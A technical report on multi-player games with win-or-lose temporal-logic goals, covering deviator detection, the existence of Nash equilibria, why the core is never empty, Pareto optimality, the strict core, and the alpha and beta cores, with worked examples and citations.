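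### Seeing who left

All of this assumes that the other players notice a deviation. The strategies in the 2021 paper take only states as input, so a deviation may go undetected when chance is involved.

Suppose player j's planned action is a, which leads to state t or state u with probability 1/2 each. Player j also has an action a′, which leads to t with certainty. At u, j loses. At t, player k chooses between "good", which makes j win, and "bad", which makes j lose. The plan is for k to play "good", and k wins in any case. Under the plan, j's goal has probability 1/2, so j is a loser.

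If k sees only states, k cannot tell at t whether j played a or a′. Since k plays "good" at t under the plan, k also plays "good" after a′. Player j can switch to a′ and win with probability 1 without anyone noticing, so the plan is not part of any equilibrium.

If k also sees actions, k can play "good" after a and "bad" after a′. Switching to a′ then lowers j's chance of winning from 1/2 to 0, and the profile is an equilibrium. Splitting t into two states, one for each action that leads there, gives k this information without changing the definition of a strategy.

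In a game without chance, a deviation that leaves the states as planned cannot change the result, because the goals depend only on the states. With chance, j can change the probabilities while producing only states that the plan also allows.

The problem also affects plans that meet the condition in Proposition 2. Let the same choice recur in every round, and let j's goal be F G t, "from some round on, always t". Under the plan, j always plays a and k always plays "good". If k ever plays "bad", play moves to a dead end where j loses, so every state reached under the plan is punishing for j, and the plan is punishing-secure. Under the plan u almost surely keeps recurring, so j loses. But every finite sequence of t's and u's is possible under the plan, so a player k who never departs from it plays "good" after all of them, and j can win by always playing a′. The proof of Proposition 2 mentions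 that the others must know whom to punish and may have to remember the whole history to do so, but here even the whole history of states is not enough.

Player k could instead watch for long runs of t. After u has occurred n times, k plays "bad" once t has come up 11 + n times in a row. If everyone follows the plan, a run gets that long with probability 2^(−(11+n)). These probabilities sum to 2^(−10) over n = 0, 1, 2, …, so the probability of a false alarm is less than one in a thousand. If j tries to see u only finitely often, the last run of t's never ends and k plays "bad". This is an equilibrium, but it doesn't sustain the plan with probability 1. A third player whose goal is never to reach the dead end would lose whenever a false alarm occurred.

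Researchers have studied how to detect the deviator mostly in games without chance. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) lets players see only states, because in a distributed system they see only the effects of actions. It turns the search for an equilibrium into a "suspect game" between two new players. One proposes a joint move in each round. The other picks the next state and tries to show that the proposals do not form an equilibrium. The suspects are the players who could have caused that state by changing only their own move, and the set shrinks as later moves rule some of them out. If two suspects remain, a single continuation must deter both.

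Berwanger and Ramanujam point out in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) that the other players can act together only once the deviator's identity is common knowledge among them. They show that an algorithm can construct finite-memory strategies for detecting the deviator if the players see the states perfectly but the actions imperfectly. No algorithm can do this in general if the players don't see the states. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) extends the suspect game to players who see a public signal instead of each other's actions. In *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (2019), players who notice a deviation send messages naming the deviator.

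### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. With randomised strategies and almost-sure goals, the switching procedure described earlier always finds an equilibrium if the game is decided after a fixed number of rounds. The procedure starts with every player randomising over all actions. Each switch can only remove possible courses of play, so players who were already winning still win after it.

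The same proof works for games that last forever if every goal that fails does so after finitely many rounds. G ¬crash is such a goal, because a play that violates it contains a crash in some round. If a player with this goal wins, every finite beginning that contains a crash has probability zero. Each player randomises over everything until first switching, so the switch makes no new beginning possible. Hence every concurrent stochastic game in which all goals have the form "never p" has a Nash equilibrium. So does every stopping game in which each player wants to end in one of certain final states, because the game ends almost surely and a bad ending takes finitely many rounds.

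The proof fails for goals of the form "eventually p". Suppose player 2 chooses in every round between staying and leaving through an exit, and player 1 has no choices. Player 1 has the goal F exit, and player 2 has the goal G ¬exit. If player 2 randomises, play almost surely reaches the exit, and player 1 wins. If player 2 switches to staying forever, player 2 wins and player 1 loses. This switch raises the probability of the infinite play that never leaves from 0 to 1, although it makes no new finite beginning of a play possible. The procedure ends in an equilibrium here because player 1 cannot respond. But the number of losers has not fallen, so the proof does not rule out that players in other games switch forever.

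For two players, another proof covers all LTL goals. If player 1 has a strategy that wins whatever player 2 does, player 1 uses it, and player 2 uses a winning reply if there is one and any strategy otherwise. Player 1 wins, and player 2 either wins or has no way to win, so this is an equilibrium. The same argument applies if player 2 has such a strategy. If neither player has one, then by the theorem of de Alfaro and Henzinger each has a punishing strategy against the other. If both use these from the start, both lose and neither can win by switching, so this is also an equilibrium.

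The last step fails with three players, because player 1 may need one strategy to punish player 2 and a different one to punish player 3, but can play only one of them.

Some existence results for players who maximise the probability of their goals carry over to almost-sure goals. If no player can raise their probability by deviating alone, then no player whose probability is below 1 can raise it to 1, so the same profile is an equilibrium for almost-sure goals. According to Alluwaym and colleagues, turn-based stochastic games, where only one player at a time has a choice, are known to have pure equilibria for probability-maximising players when the goals belong to a class that includes all of LTL.

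Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, describe a simpler kind of equilibrium for turn-based games with pessimists and non-negative payoffs. If each player wants to reach one of certain final states almost surely, there is an equilibrium in memoryless strategies, and an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time.

The question that Gutierrez and colleagues left open in 2021 has therefore narrowed, but it still seems to be open for games with three or more players, simultaneous moves and goals such as F a on infinite play. Stan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that questions about Nash equilibria with such goals are challenging even in games with finitely many states.

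Researchers disagree about whether an equilibrium always exists when players maximise the probability of achieving their goals. Alluwaym and colleagues write that equilibria need not exist in concurrent games with goals of the form "eventually p". Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, call the question open because a published two-player counterexample turned out to be flawed. A correct two-player counterexample would not answer the question for almost-sure goals, since every two-player game with such goals has an equilibrium.

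## What a coalition can guarantee: how the core works and why it is never empty

It still seems to be an open question whether every game with three or more players has a Nash equilibrium, but every game has at least one core profile. The proof takes only a few lines because you can check whether a profile is in the core just by knowing who loses, without knowing how the other players would respond to a deviation, as you must for a Nash equilibrium.

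### Only the losers matter

A strategy profile is in the core exactly when no coalition of players who lose under it can guarantee that all its members win.

Under the definition of the core, a deviating coalition must be fulfilled and all its members must be losers. Whether it is fulfilled doesn't depend on the profile it leaves, so the profile matters only because it determines who loses. Enqvist and Goranko (2022) note this in passing in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) use it to test a given profile by working out who loses and then checking whether any group of losers is fulfilled.

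Threats therefore make no difference to whether a profile is in the core. In the door game, the profile in which player j stops instead of knocking is a Nash equilibrium only if k would have kept the door shut, but it is in the core either way. Player j loses but cannot guarantee a win by knocking, because k can keep the door shut. A deviation rules a profile out of the core only if it succeeds against the worst possible reply, so it doesn't matter whether k's strategy includes that reply.

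The test also takes place only at the start of the game. Suppose a fair coin sends play either to a dead end or to a room with a button, and player j wins by pressing the button. At the start, j can win with probability at most 1/2, so j is not fulfilled. A profile in which j never presses the button is therefore in the core and is also a Nash equilibrium, even though j could win for certain once in the room.

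If a profile is in the core, so is every profile whose losers are a subset of its losers, because a smaller set of losers contains no new coalitions. Two profiles with the same losers are therefore either both in the core or both outside it. Nash equilibrium does not have this property. In the four-player game with the matching pennies, everyone stays outside and loses in every pure equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 enter, three of the four players win, but no pure profile in which they enter is an equilibrium.

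A game with n players has 2^n − 1 coalitions, so a finite list of the fulfilled coalitions describes the whole core, even though the players have infinitely many strategies.

### What a fulfilled coalition can expect

Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) prove three facts about fulfilled coalitions in games without chance:

- For every fulfilled coalition, there is a core profile in which all its members win.
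- In every core profile, at least one member of every fulfilled coalition wins.
- The other members of a fulfilled coalition may lose in a particular core profile.

A profile is in the core exactly when every fulfilled coalition has at least one winning member. This is equivalent to the loser test, because a fulfilled coalition with no winner is a fulfilled coalition of losers.

This guarantee is strong for a coalition of one, because a player who can secure a win alone wins in every core profile. The servers that can keep resending their messages are an example. The guarantee is also strong when all members share a goal, because if one wins, they all do. This is why the data arrive in every core profile of the sender–receiver game. When members have different goals, only one of them may win.

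The paper's example has three states: start, up and down. In the start state, player 1 chooses whether play moves to up or down, where it stays forever. Players 2 and 3 have no choices. Player 2 wants play to be in the up state from the second round on, and player 3 wants it to be in the down state. Player 1's goal is "true", so player 1 always wins.

The coalition of players 1 and 3 is fulfilled because player 1 can move down, and the coalition of players 1 and 2 is fulfilled because player 1 can move up. If player 1 moves up, players 1 and 2 win and player 3 loses. Player 3 could win with player 1's help, but player 1 already wins and so cannot belong to a coalition of losers. Player 3 cannot win alone, so the profile is in the core. By the same reasoning, the profile in which player 1 moves down is also in the core.

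Every profile of this game is in the core, because player 1 belongs to every fulfilled coalition and never loses. If player 1 tosses a coin to choose the direction, neither player 2 nor player 3 wins with probability 1, but the profile is still in the core.

A coalition may be able to secure all its members' goals without every core profile satisfying them. Stan and colleagues describe a game with a sender, a receiver and an attacker who can scramble a message by guessing its type. The sender wants the queue never to exceed k messages, the receiver wants a correct message to arrive, and the attacker wants at least one of these goals to fail. The sender and the receiver can secure both goals together, and Stan and colleagues state that both hold in every core profile. But suppose the rules let the sender stay silent forever, and it does. The queue then stays empty, so the sender wins and the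 receiver loses. The receiver cannot produce a message alone, and it cannot recruit the sender, who is already winning. This profile is therefore in the core although the receiver's goal fails.

### Why there is always a core profile

The existence proof relies on the fact that if two fulfilled coalitions C and D have no member in common, their union is also fulfilled. Each coalition plays the strategy that guarantees its win. C then wins whatever the players outside it do, including those in D, and the same is true of D.

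This fails for coalitions that overlap, because the shared members may need to take two different actions at once. In the up/down game, player 1 would have to move up for player 2 and down for player 3.

The following procedure finds a core profile:

1. Start with any profile.
2. If no coalition of losers is fulfilled, stop. The profile is in the core.
3. Otherwise, choose a fulfilled coalition of losers. Its members switch to their guaranteed joint strategy and keep it for good, while everyone else plays as before.
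4. Go back to step 2.

Players who have switched are guaranteed winners, meaning they win whatever anyone else does. They therefore never belong to a later coalition of losers, so each switch adds at least one new guaranteed winner. With n players, the procedure stops after at most n switches.

Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) use the same construction but argue that it ends because the set of losers shrinks with each switch. That isn't always true, because a switch can make players lose who were winning only by accident.

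For example, suppose player 1 turns a sign left or right. Player 2 then sees the sign and walks left or right. Player 3 has no choices. Player 1 wins if the sign points left, player 2 wins by walking the way the sign points, and player 3 wins if the sign points right. Their initial strategies are for player 1 to turn the sign right and player 2 to walk right regardless of the sign.

| Profile | Guaranteed winners | All winners | Losers |
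|---|---|---|---|
| Sign right, player 2 always walks right | none | 2, 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 switches to "left" | 1 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Player 2 switches to "follow the sign" | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |

Player 1 can win alone, so player 1 switches first. Players 2 and 3 had been winning only because the sign happened to point right, and now they both lose. Player 2 can also win alone and switches next. Player 3 cannot do anything, so the procedure stops with a core profile. The number of losers went from one to two and back to one, while the number of guaranteed winners rose from zero to one to two.

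For any fulfilled coalition, there is a core profile in which all its members win. To prove this, we start the procedure with the coalition already playing its guaranteed strategy. Its members are then guaranteed to win from the beginning and still win at the end.

The core can also be proved non-empty without a step-by-step construction. Suppose the members of a fulfilled coalition that is not part of a larger fulfilled one play their guaranteed strategy. If some coalition of losers were also fulfilled, the two together would form a larger fulfilled coalition, which is impossible. So the profile is in the core. If the game has no fulfilled coalition, every profile is in the core.

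This version shows how permissive the core is. Once such a coalition plays its guaranteed strategy, the profile remains in the core whatever the other players do, even if they play badly.

### Goals met with probability 1

The original proof is for games without chance and for pure strategies. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) remark that it extends to stochastic games, and Stan and colleagues apply it to games with infinitely many states.

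The argument carries over because it uses only two properties of winning. First, under any given profile, each player either wins or does not. Second, a guaranteed strategy works against every strategy the others could choose, including randomised ones and ones with infinite memory. Both properties hold whether "winning" means that the goal holds on a single play or that it holds with probability 1.

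A coalition now has to guarantee a win only with probability 1. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in every round, and player 1 wants the coins to match at least once. If player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round, the probability of no match in the first m rounds is 2^(−m), whatever player 2 does. Player 1 therefore gets a match with probability 1 and is a fulfilled coalition of one, even though the coins never match on some infinite plays.

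The switching procedure for Nash equilibria failed on infinite play because a player's win could depend on another player randomising forever. The procedure for the core treats a player who wins this way as an accidental winner, who does not count towards progress.

The proof also does not use the theorem of de Alfaro and Henzinger, which the existence proof for two-player Nash equilibria needs and which can fail if players have only finite memory. The core depends only on whether a coalition has a guaranteed strategy, so the same procedure works if all players, including those who reply, are limited to finite-memory strategies or to memoryless ones.

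### Where the proof needs goals that are simply met or not met

The result depends on players having nothing more to gain once they have won. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, contrasts such win-or-lose goals with mean-payoff preferences, under which each player wants the highest possible long-run average reward per round. A coalition with win-or-lose goals needs to reach the same threshold whichever profile it leaves, whereas with mean payoffs it has to beat what its members get under that particular profile.

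Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) give a three-player game of this kind with an empty core. Play starts in a state P, and each player chooses H or T. Depending on the choices, play stays in P or moves to R, B or Y, where it remains forever.

| Final state | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who can force play there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2, by both playing H |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 3, by playing T and H |
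| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3, by both playing T |

No profile is stable. Everyone gets −1 per round in P, so all three players would rather leave it. If play ends in R, players 2 and 3 both do better by forcing B. If it ends in B, players 1 and 3 both do better by forcing Y. If it ends in Y, players 1 and 2 both do better by forcing R.

In a win-or-lose version of the same game, each player wins by ending up with more than 0. Players 1 and 2 win in R. Player 3 loses but cannot force a different outcome alone, so R is in the core, and so are B and Y. The move from R to B no longer happens because it needs player 2, who already wins in R.

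### Agreements that bind

The core assumes that the members of a coalition can commit to a joint strategy. Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) mention contracts and other formal or informal mechanisms for this, but do not model them. The players reach agreement before play begins, and the model does not represent how they negotiate, what an agreement costs or what happens to someone who breaks it.

With win-or-lose goals, the assumption is weaker than it sounds. If a fulfilled coalition plays its guaranteed strategy, every member wins, so, as with the sender and the receiver, no member or group of members can gain by breaking the agreement.

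A contract matters when one member has to help another after their own goal is already secured. Suppose each player wins exactly when the other helps them, and player 2 chooses first whether to help. If neither would help the other, both lose. This strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 gains nothing by helping a player who would not reciprocate. It is not in the core, because the two could agree to help each other and both win.

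But by the time player 1 moves, it has already won and has no reason to keep the promise. If player 1 cares only about the goals, it has no reason to break the promise either. If helping took even a little effort that the goals don't account for, player 2 would need an enforceable agreement.

Even with binding agreements, the core contains the profile in which player 2 helps and player 1 does not. Player 1 wins, so player 2 is the only loser and cannot guarantee its goal alone. The agreements allow losers to cooperate but do not require a winner to join them.

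Enqvist and Goranko discuss a similar problem, in which Alice and Bob want to exchange passwords but don't trust each other. They propose an alternative to Nash equilibrium called a co-equilibrium. The players achieve a common objective if they all follow the profile, and each player's strategy also secures that player's own goal even if everyone else deviates, so nobody needs a contract to be safe. Such a profile exists only if each player is a fulfilled coalition of one, which is not true of the sender or the receiver. In games where it does exist, everyone wins in every core profile and in every Nash equilibrium. Enqvist and Goranko call it an ideal case that often cannot be achieved.

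They also object to Nash equilibrium with win-or-lose goals because losers have no reason to stick to their strategies, since nothing worse can happen to them. The same objection applies to the core. In the game with the matching pennies, a player who loses the coin game in a core profile can turn over their own coin without anyone's agreement, and would win by doing so if the opponent left theirs alone.

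Without binding agreements, then, the core is a better guide to which profiles will not last than to which will. If a profile is outside the core, some group of losers could all win, and they mostly need only to find each other and coordinate, but a single player may still have a reason to leave a profile inside the core. In the matching-pennies game, we can safely predict that players 1 and 2 will win, because together they can guarantee it, but we cannot safely predict which of players 3 and 4 will win.

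## Are core outcomes Pareto-optimal?

In the game where two players each need the other's help to win, the core contains the profile in which only player 2 helps, even though player 1 could also help without being worse off, and then both would win. Yet Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) write of core profiles, at the end of their sender–receiver example, that "in general they are always Pareto-optimal". They neither prove this nor define Pareto-optimality.

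### Two meanings of Pareto-optimal

*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) defines weak and strong Pareto optimality for strategy profiles. A profile is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other profile makes every player strictly better off, and strongly Pareto-optimal if no other profile makes some player better off without making anyone worse off.

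When each player either wins or loses, a profile with at least one winner is weakly Pareto-optimal, because a winner cannot do any better. A profile σ is strongly Pareto-optimal if no profile has all the winners of σ and at least one more.

The two versions coincide if all players have the same goal, because then either everyone wins or nobody does. The sender and the receiver share a goal, so we cannot tell from their game which version the remark refers to.

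### The weak version holds but rules out little

Every core profile is weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose σ is in the core and some profile τ makes everyone strictly better off. Then every player loses under σ and wins under τ. The coalition of all players can switch to τ, and no one is outside it to interfere. This coalition is therefore a fulfilled coalition of losers, which contradicts σ being in the core.

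Weak Pareto optimality rules out a profile only if nobody wins under it and everybody could win under another one. If one player's goal is "true", someone wins under every profile, so every profile is weakly Pareto-optimal. Every profile is also weakly Pareto-optimal if one player's goal is impossible, because then no profile makes everyone win.

For example, if we add a bystander with no choices and the goal "true" to the sender–receiver game, the profile where the sender and the receiver idle forever becomes weakly Pareto-optimal, because the bystander always wins. The profile is still outside the core, because the sender and the receiver can both win by switching together. Weak Pareto optimality only rules out beneficial deviations by all three players together, while the core rules them out for all seven coalitions.

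### Core profiles that someone could improve for free

The up/down game without player 3 is a counterexample to the strong version of the remark. Player 1 chooses the direction and has the goal "true", and player 2 has the goal F up.

If player 1 moves down, player 1 wins and player 2 loses. Player 2 cannot win by deviating alone, and player 1 cannot join a coalition of losers because player 1 already wins, so "down" is in the core. It is even a strong Nash equilibrium. But it is not strongly Pareto-optimal, because both players would win if player 1 moved up. "Down" would still be in the core with ninety-nine players in player 2's position.

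*Cores in discrete exchange economies with complex endowments* (2020) traces this problem to Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf's 1974 paper on markets for indivisible goods such as houses. In one of its examples, an inefficient allocation is in the core because every coalition that could improve on it needs agent 1, who would gain nothing and so does not join.

Core outcomes can fail to be strongly Pareto-optimal even when no player has a trivial goal. In a game from Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), two players each choose a or b once, and every profile is in the core, including (b, b), where neither player wins. Under (a, b), player 2 wins and player 1 still loses, so (b, b) is not strongly Pareto-optimal.

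*Boolean Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2015) contains a similar example, in which players divide into groups and each is either satisfied or dissatisfied with their own group. Player 1 wants a group of at least three, and player 2 wants a group of exactly three. Player 3 wants to be with player 1 or player 2, but not with player 4. Player 4 does not want to be with both player 2 and player 3.

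If the groups are {1, 4} and {2, 3}, players 1 and 2 are dissatisfied. They cannot improve their outcome on their own, because there are only two of them, so this division is in the core. But the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4} satisfy all four players.

### Matching pennies: an improvement that one player would regret

Randomisation can also produce core profiles that are not strongly Pareto-optimal. In matching pennies without the room, player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If both toss fair coins, both lose, but the profile is a Nash equilibrium and in the core for the same reasons as in the game with the room.

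If both chose heads for certain instead, player 1 would win and player 2 would lose as before. This counts as a Pareto improvement.

Player 2's chance of winning falls from one half to zero, but this doesn't count as a loss under almost-sure goals because player 2 fails the goal either way. If players instead wanted to maximize their chances of winning, the fair-coin profile would be strongly Pareto-optimal, because the two chances always add up to 1. This counterexample therefore depends on how the game defines winning. The up/down game is a counterexample under either definition, because moving up raises player 2's chance from 0 to 1 and leaves player 1's chance at 1.

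Matching pennies also shows that a game may have no strongly Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. One player wins only if the coins are certain to match, and the other only if they are certain to differ, so someone wins only when both players choose a side with certainty. The strongly Pareto-optimal profiles are therefore the four pure ones. In each of them, the loser could win by turning over their own coin, so none is a Nash equilibrium.

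### A Pareto improvement never leaves the core

A core profile may not be strongly Pareto-optimal, but the core always contains a profile that is. Suppose σ is in the core and τ is a Pareto improvement on it, so that all winners under σ also win under τ, and at least one other player does too. Every player who loses under τ also loses under σ, so if a coalition of losers under τ were fulfilled, σ would not be in the core. Therefore τ is also in the core.

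Each improvement adds at least one winner, so with n players there can be at most n improvements in a row. Any core profile that is not strongly Pareto-optimal can therefore be improved to a core profile that is. Since the core is never empty, every game has a strongly Pareto-optimal core profile.

The switching procedure that proves the core non-empty does not always find a strongly Pareto-optimal profile. If it starts at "down" in the two-player up/down game, it stops immediately, because player 2 is the only loser and can do nothing to change the outcome. To reach a strongly Pareto-optimal profile, all players would then have to keep moving to profiles with more winners until no such profile exists.

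Nash equilibria are not closed under improvement in this way. In matching pennies, if both players switch from tossing coins to choosing heads, the new profile improves on an equilibrium but is not one itself. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (2009) proves a partly similar result for strong Nash equilibria. In a class of finite games where coalitions cannot keep making profitable switches forever, at least one strong Nash equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal.

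The closure argument also works for players with numerical payoffs. If a coalition can guarantee all its members more than they get under the improved profile, it can also guarantee them more than they get under the original one. With long-run average payoffs, however, the core may be empty, in which case there is no core outcome to improve.

The players have no incentive to make these improvements. In the up/down game, player 1 wins either way and has no reason to prefer up. But if a player loses in a core profile and the others could help that player without becoming worse off, a designer who recommends profiles to the players can recommend a better one that is also in the core.

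### When every core profile is optimal

If all players share one goal and some profile achieves it, then every core profile achieves it. Otherwise everyone would lose and could switch together to a profile that achieves the goal. The sender and the receiver are an example.

The 2023 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues uses a similar example to illustrate the benefits of the core. In each round, player 1 sets a variable p to true or false, and player 2 does the same for q. Both players want p and q to be true forever. There is a Nash equilibrium in which both variables are always false, but both players win in every core profile.

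Core outcomes may not be strongly Pareto-optimal even when the players' goals are compatible. In the two-player up/down game, both players can win at once, but "down" is still in the core. F up holds in every strongly Pareto-optimal profile but only in some core profiles, so a reader who relied on the remark about Pareto optimality would wrongly conclude that it holds in every core profile.

### Optimal profiles outside the core

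A strongly Pareto-optimal profile can also be outside the core. Suppose player 1 again chooses between up and down but now wants up, while player 2 has no choices and wants down. The profile where player 1 moves down is strongly Pareto-optimal, because player 1 can win only if player 2 loses. But player 1 can win alone by moving up, so the profile is neither in the core nor a Nash equilibrium.

In the left–right game, two players can take a win from a third in the same way. A change is not a Pareto improvement if it makes any player worse off, but a coalition can deviate even if that makes players outside it worse off.

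A profile can also be in the core and strongly Pareto-optimal without being desirable. In the game with an attacker that Stan and colleagues describe, one such profile has the sender stay silent forever. The sender and the attacker win, and the receiver loses. The attacker wants one of the other two to fail, so the three can never all win, and the profile is strongly Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality gives the attacker's goal the same weight as everyone else's, which may not be what the designer of a communication system wants.

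### Letting indifferent players join

"Down" is in the core because player 1, who already wins, cannot join a coalition with player 2. The strict core removes this restriction. It allows a coalition to deviate if it has a joint strategy with two effects, whatever the other players do:

- Every member who was winning still wins.
- At least one particular member who was losing now wins.

Other members who were losing may still lose. A profile is in the strict core if no coalition can deviate in this way. Any deviation that the ordinary core allows is also allowed here, so the strict core is contained in the ordinary core. Economists often call the strict core the "strong core" and the ordinary core the "weak core", but Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) use "strong core" for a different concept, which restricts how the other players may reply.

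Every profile in the strict core is strongly Pareto-optimal. If τ is a Pareto improvement on σ, then σ is not in the strict core, because the coalition of all players can switch to τ, where every winner still wins and at least one other player wins too. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) uses the same argument for markets, with the coalition of all traders.

The proof only works if losers may join a deviating coalition without gaining anything. In matching pennies, for example, the players can deviate from the fair-coin profile by both choosing heads. Player 1 then wins, but only with the help of player 2, who loses both before and after the deviation. If every member of a deviating coalition had to end up a winner, the fair-coin profile would be stable.

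The table compares profiles from matching pennies and from two versions of the up/down game. In the three-player version, player 3 wants down.

| Profile | Winners | Nash equilibrium | Core | Strongly Pareto-optimal | Strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player up/down: up | 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-player up/down: down | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Matching pennies: both heads | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
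| Matching pennies: two fair coins | none | yes | yes | no | no |
| Three-player up/down: up | 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Three-player up/down: player 1 tosses a coin | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |

### The strict core can be empty

The strict core of the three-player game is empty. If player 1 moves up for certain, players 1 and 3 can deviate by moving down, since player 1 still wins and player 3 now does too. Likewise, if player 1 moves down for certain, players 1 and 2 can deviate by moving up. If player 1 randomises, players 2 and 3 both lose, and either can win by deviating with player 1.

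The strict core can be empty in other settings too. In *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences* (2022), a firm with one vacancy is indifferent between two workers, and the strict core is empty because the worker left out can always replace the one hired. Aziz and colleagues describe three players where players 1 and 3 each want to be with player 2, who is happy with either. If everyone wants a group of exactly two, the strict core is empty because the player left out can always pair with player 2 instead. The ordinary core of their games is never empty.

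An empty strict core requires at least three players. With two players, there are three cases:

- If some profile makes both win, it is in the strict core, because there is no loser who could gain.
- If they cannot both win but one of them can guarantee a win alone, any profile in which that player does so is in the strict core. The other player cannot also guarantee a win, since then both could win, and the two together cannot improve on the profile.
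- If neither can guarantee a win alone, only the coalition of both players could deviate, so every strongly Pareto-optimal profile is in the strict core.

*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) defines a stricter version of strong Nash equilibrium, called super strong Nash equilibrium, which must be strongly Pareto-optimal for every coalition while the other players keep their strategies. The three-player up/down game has no such equilibrium, because player 1 and whichever player is losing can always switch strategies together.

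### Which core to use

Whether indifferent players should be able to join a deviating coalition depends on what the core is meant to describe. *Cores in discrete exchange economies with complex endowments* describes the strict core as more appealing because it is efficient. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* points out that the ordinary core concerns whether a group has a reason to organise a trade. Player 1 in the up/down game has no such reason. Even a small favour from player 2 would provide one, but the players' goals don't allow for favours.

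*Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core in Mixed-Ownership Object Allocation Problems* (2026) studies the exclusion core, another solution for markets, which is never empty and contains only efficient allocations. The exclusion core is based on owners' power to exclude others from what they own, but players with temporal-logic goals own nothing in this sense.

For these players, a simpler solution is to keep the ordinary core and discard the profiles in it that are not strongly Pareto-optimal, since every game has core profiles that are. In the two-player up/down game, this leaves only "up". In the three-player game, it leaves both "up" and "down" and removes the coin toss, under which neither player 2 nor player 3 wins.

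## What the other players may do in reply

A coalition that leaves an agreement has to guess what everyone else will do next, and whether any agreement is stable can depend on that guess. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, discusses an example by Eric Maskin in which three players can produce a public good and share its value in money. All three together produce 24. If only two cooperate, they get 12, 13 or 14 between them, depending on the pair, and the third gets 9 without contributing. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0.

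Suppose each player expects the other two to keep cooperating if it leaves. Each then demands at least 9, which adds up to 27, so no division of the 24 is stable. If each player instead expects the other two to split up, it expects to get 0 by leaving alone. Equal shares of 8 are then stable, because any two players together already get 16 and could get at most 14 without the third.

The same question arises when players have temporal-logic goals. The core described so far assumes that the players outside the coalition, the outsiders, reply in the worst way for the coalition. Other assumptions about their reply lead to other cores.

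### One strategy for all replies, or one for each

Aumann distinguished two senses in which a coalition C can bring about a result. For players who either win or lose, they are:

- α: C has one joint strategy that makes all its members win against every joint strategy of the outsiders. Such a C is a fulfilled coalition.
- β: for every joint strategy of the outsiders, C has a joint strategy that makes all its members win against it. C may need a different one each time.

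The α-core consists of the profiles whose losers include no coalition with the α property, so it is the core of the earlier sections. The β-core is defined in the same way with the β property. Chander explains that under α the coalition commits first and the outsiders reply, while under β the order is reversed. Seeing the outsiders' choice first never hurts a coalition, so every coalition with the α property also has the β property, and the β-core lies inside the α-core. The β-core contains every strong Nash equilibrium, because a coalition with an answer to everything the outsiders could play also has an answer to what they are playing now.

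Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) describe the β-core in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the outsiders choose the harshest punishment and the coalition responds as well as it can, which agrees with Aumann. In another, they call the β-core optimistic and require only that the coalition gains under at least one way the remaining players might group. This report follows Aumann's definition, which requires the coalition to have an answer even in the worst case.

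In matching pennies with pure strategies, the α-core contains all four profiles and the β-core is empty. There is no α coalition because neither player has a choice that wins against both of the opponent's choices. But each player could win if they knew the opponent's choice, so each is a β coalition alone, and one of them loses in every profile. The proof that the core is never empty merges two fulfilled coalitions with no common member. That step fails for β coalitions here because the two players cannot both win.

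Randomisation does not always remove the difference. In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 form a coalition and jointly choose a row, while player 3 chooses a column. The entries are the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The coalition wants each member to get at least 0 on average. If it knows that player 3 chooses left with probability q, it can choose top with probability 1 − q. The outcomes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are then equally likely, and both members get 0 on average. But no fixed strategy works against both columns, because any chance of top gives player 2 an average below 0 if player 3 chooses left, and any chance of bottom gives player 1 an average below 0 if player 3 chooses right.

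Aumann found the α property more straightforward but suspected that β would be more significant. If the same game is repeated forever and players care about their long-run average payoffs, the payoffs of the strong equilibria are exactly those in the β-core. Existence results have mostly concerned the α-core. Scarf (1971), in *On the existence of a cooperative solution*, gave conditions under which it is not empty, and Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, extended such results to players who cannot rank every pair of outcomes.

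### Separate coins can empty the β-core

Aumann's example works because what one member gains, the other loses. This trade-off cannot arise with almost-sure goals, because two formulas both have probability 1 exactly when their conjunction does. A coalition therefore has, in effect, a single goal, which is the conjunction of its members' goals.

By a theorem of de Alfaro and Henzinger, two-player games with unlimited memory are determined, meaning that either a player has a strategy that wins against every opposing strategy, or the opponent has one strategy that no reply can beat. A player who is not an α coalition is therefore not a β coalition either, and the α-core equals the β-core.

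With more players, the theorem applies only if the players on each side can share a secret coin. The earlier game also separates α from β. In that game, player j scores a miss by not matching the common choice of k and l, and play ends once k and l disagree. Here player j wants the misses to stop eventually, while k and l have the opposite goal, G F miss, which requires infinitely many misses.

For any separate strategies of k and l, player j can win by betting on the side where they are more likely to agree, so j is a β coalition. For any strategy of j, players k and l can both choose the side that j is less likely to choose. They then never disagree, and j misses with probability at least 1/2 in every round, so j almost surely misses infinitely often. So k and l together are also a β coalition.

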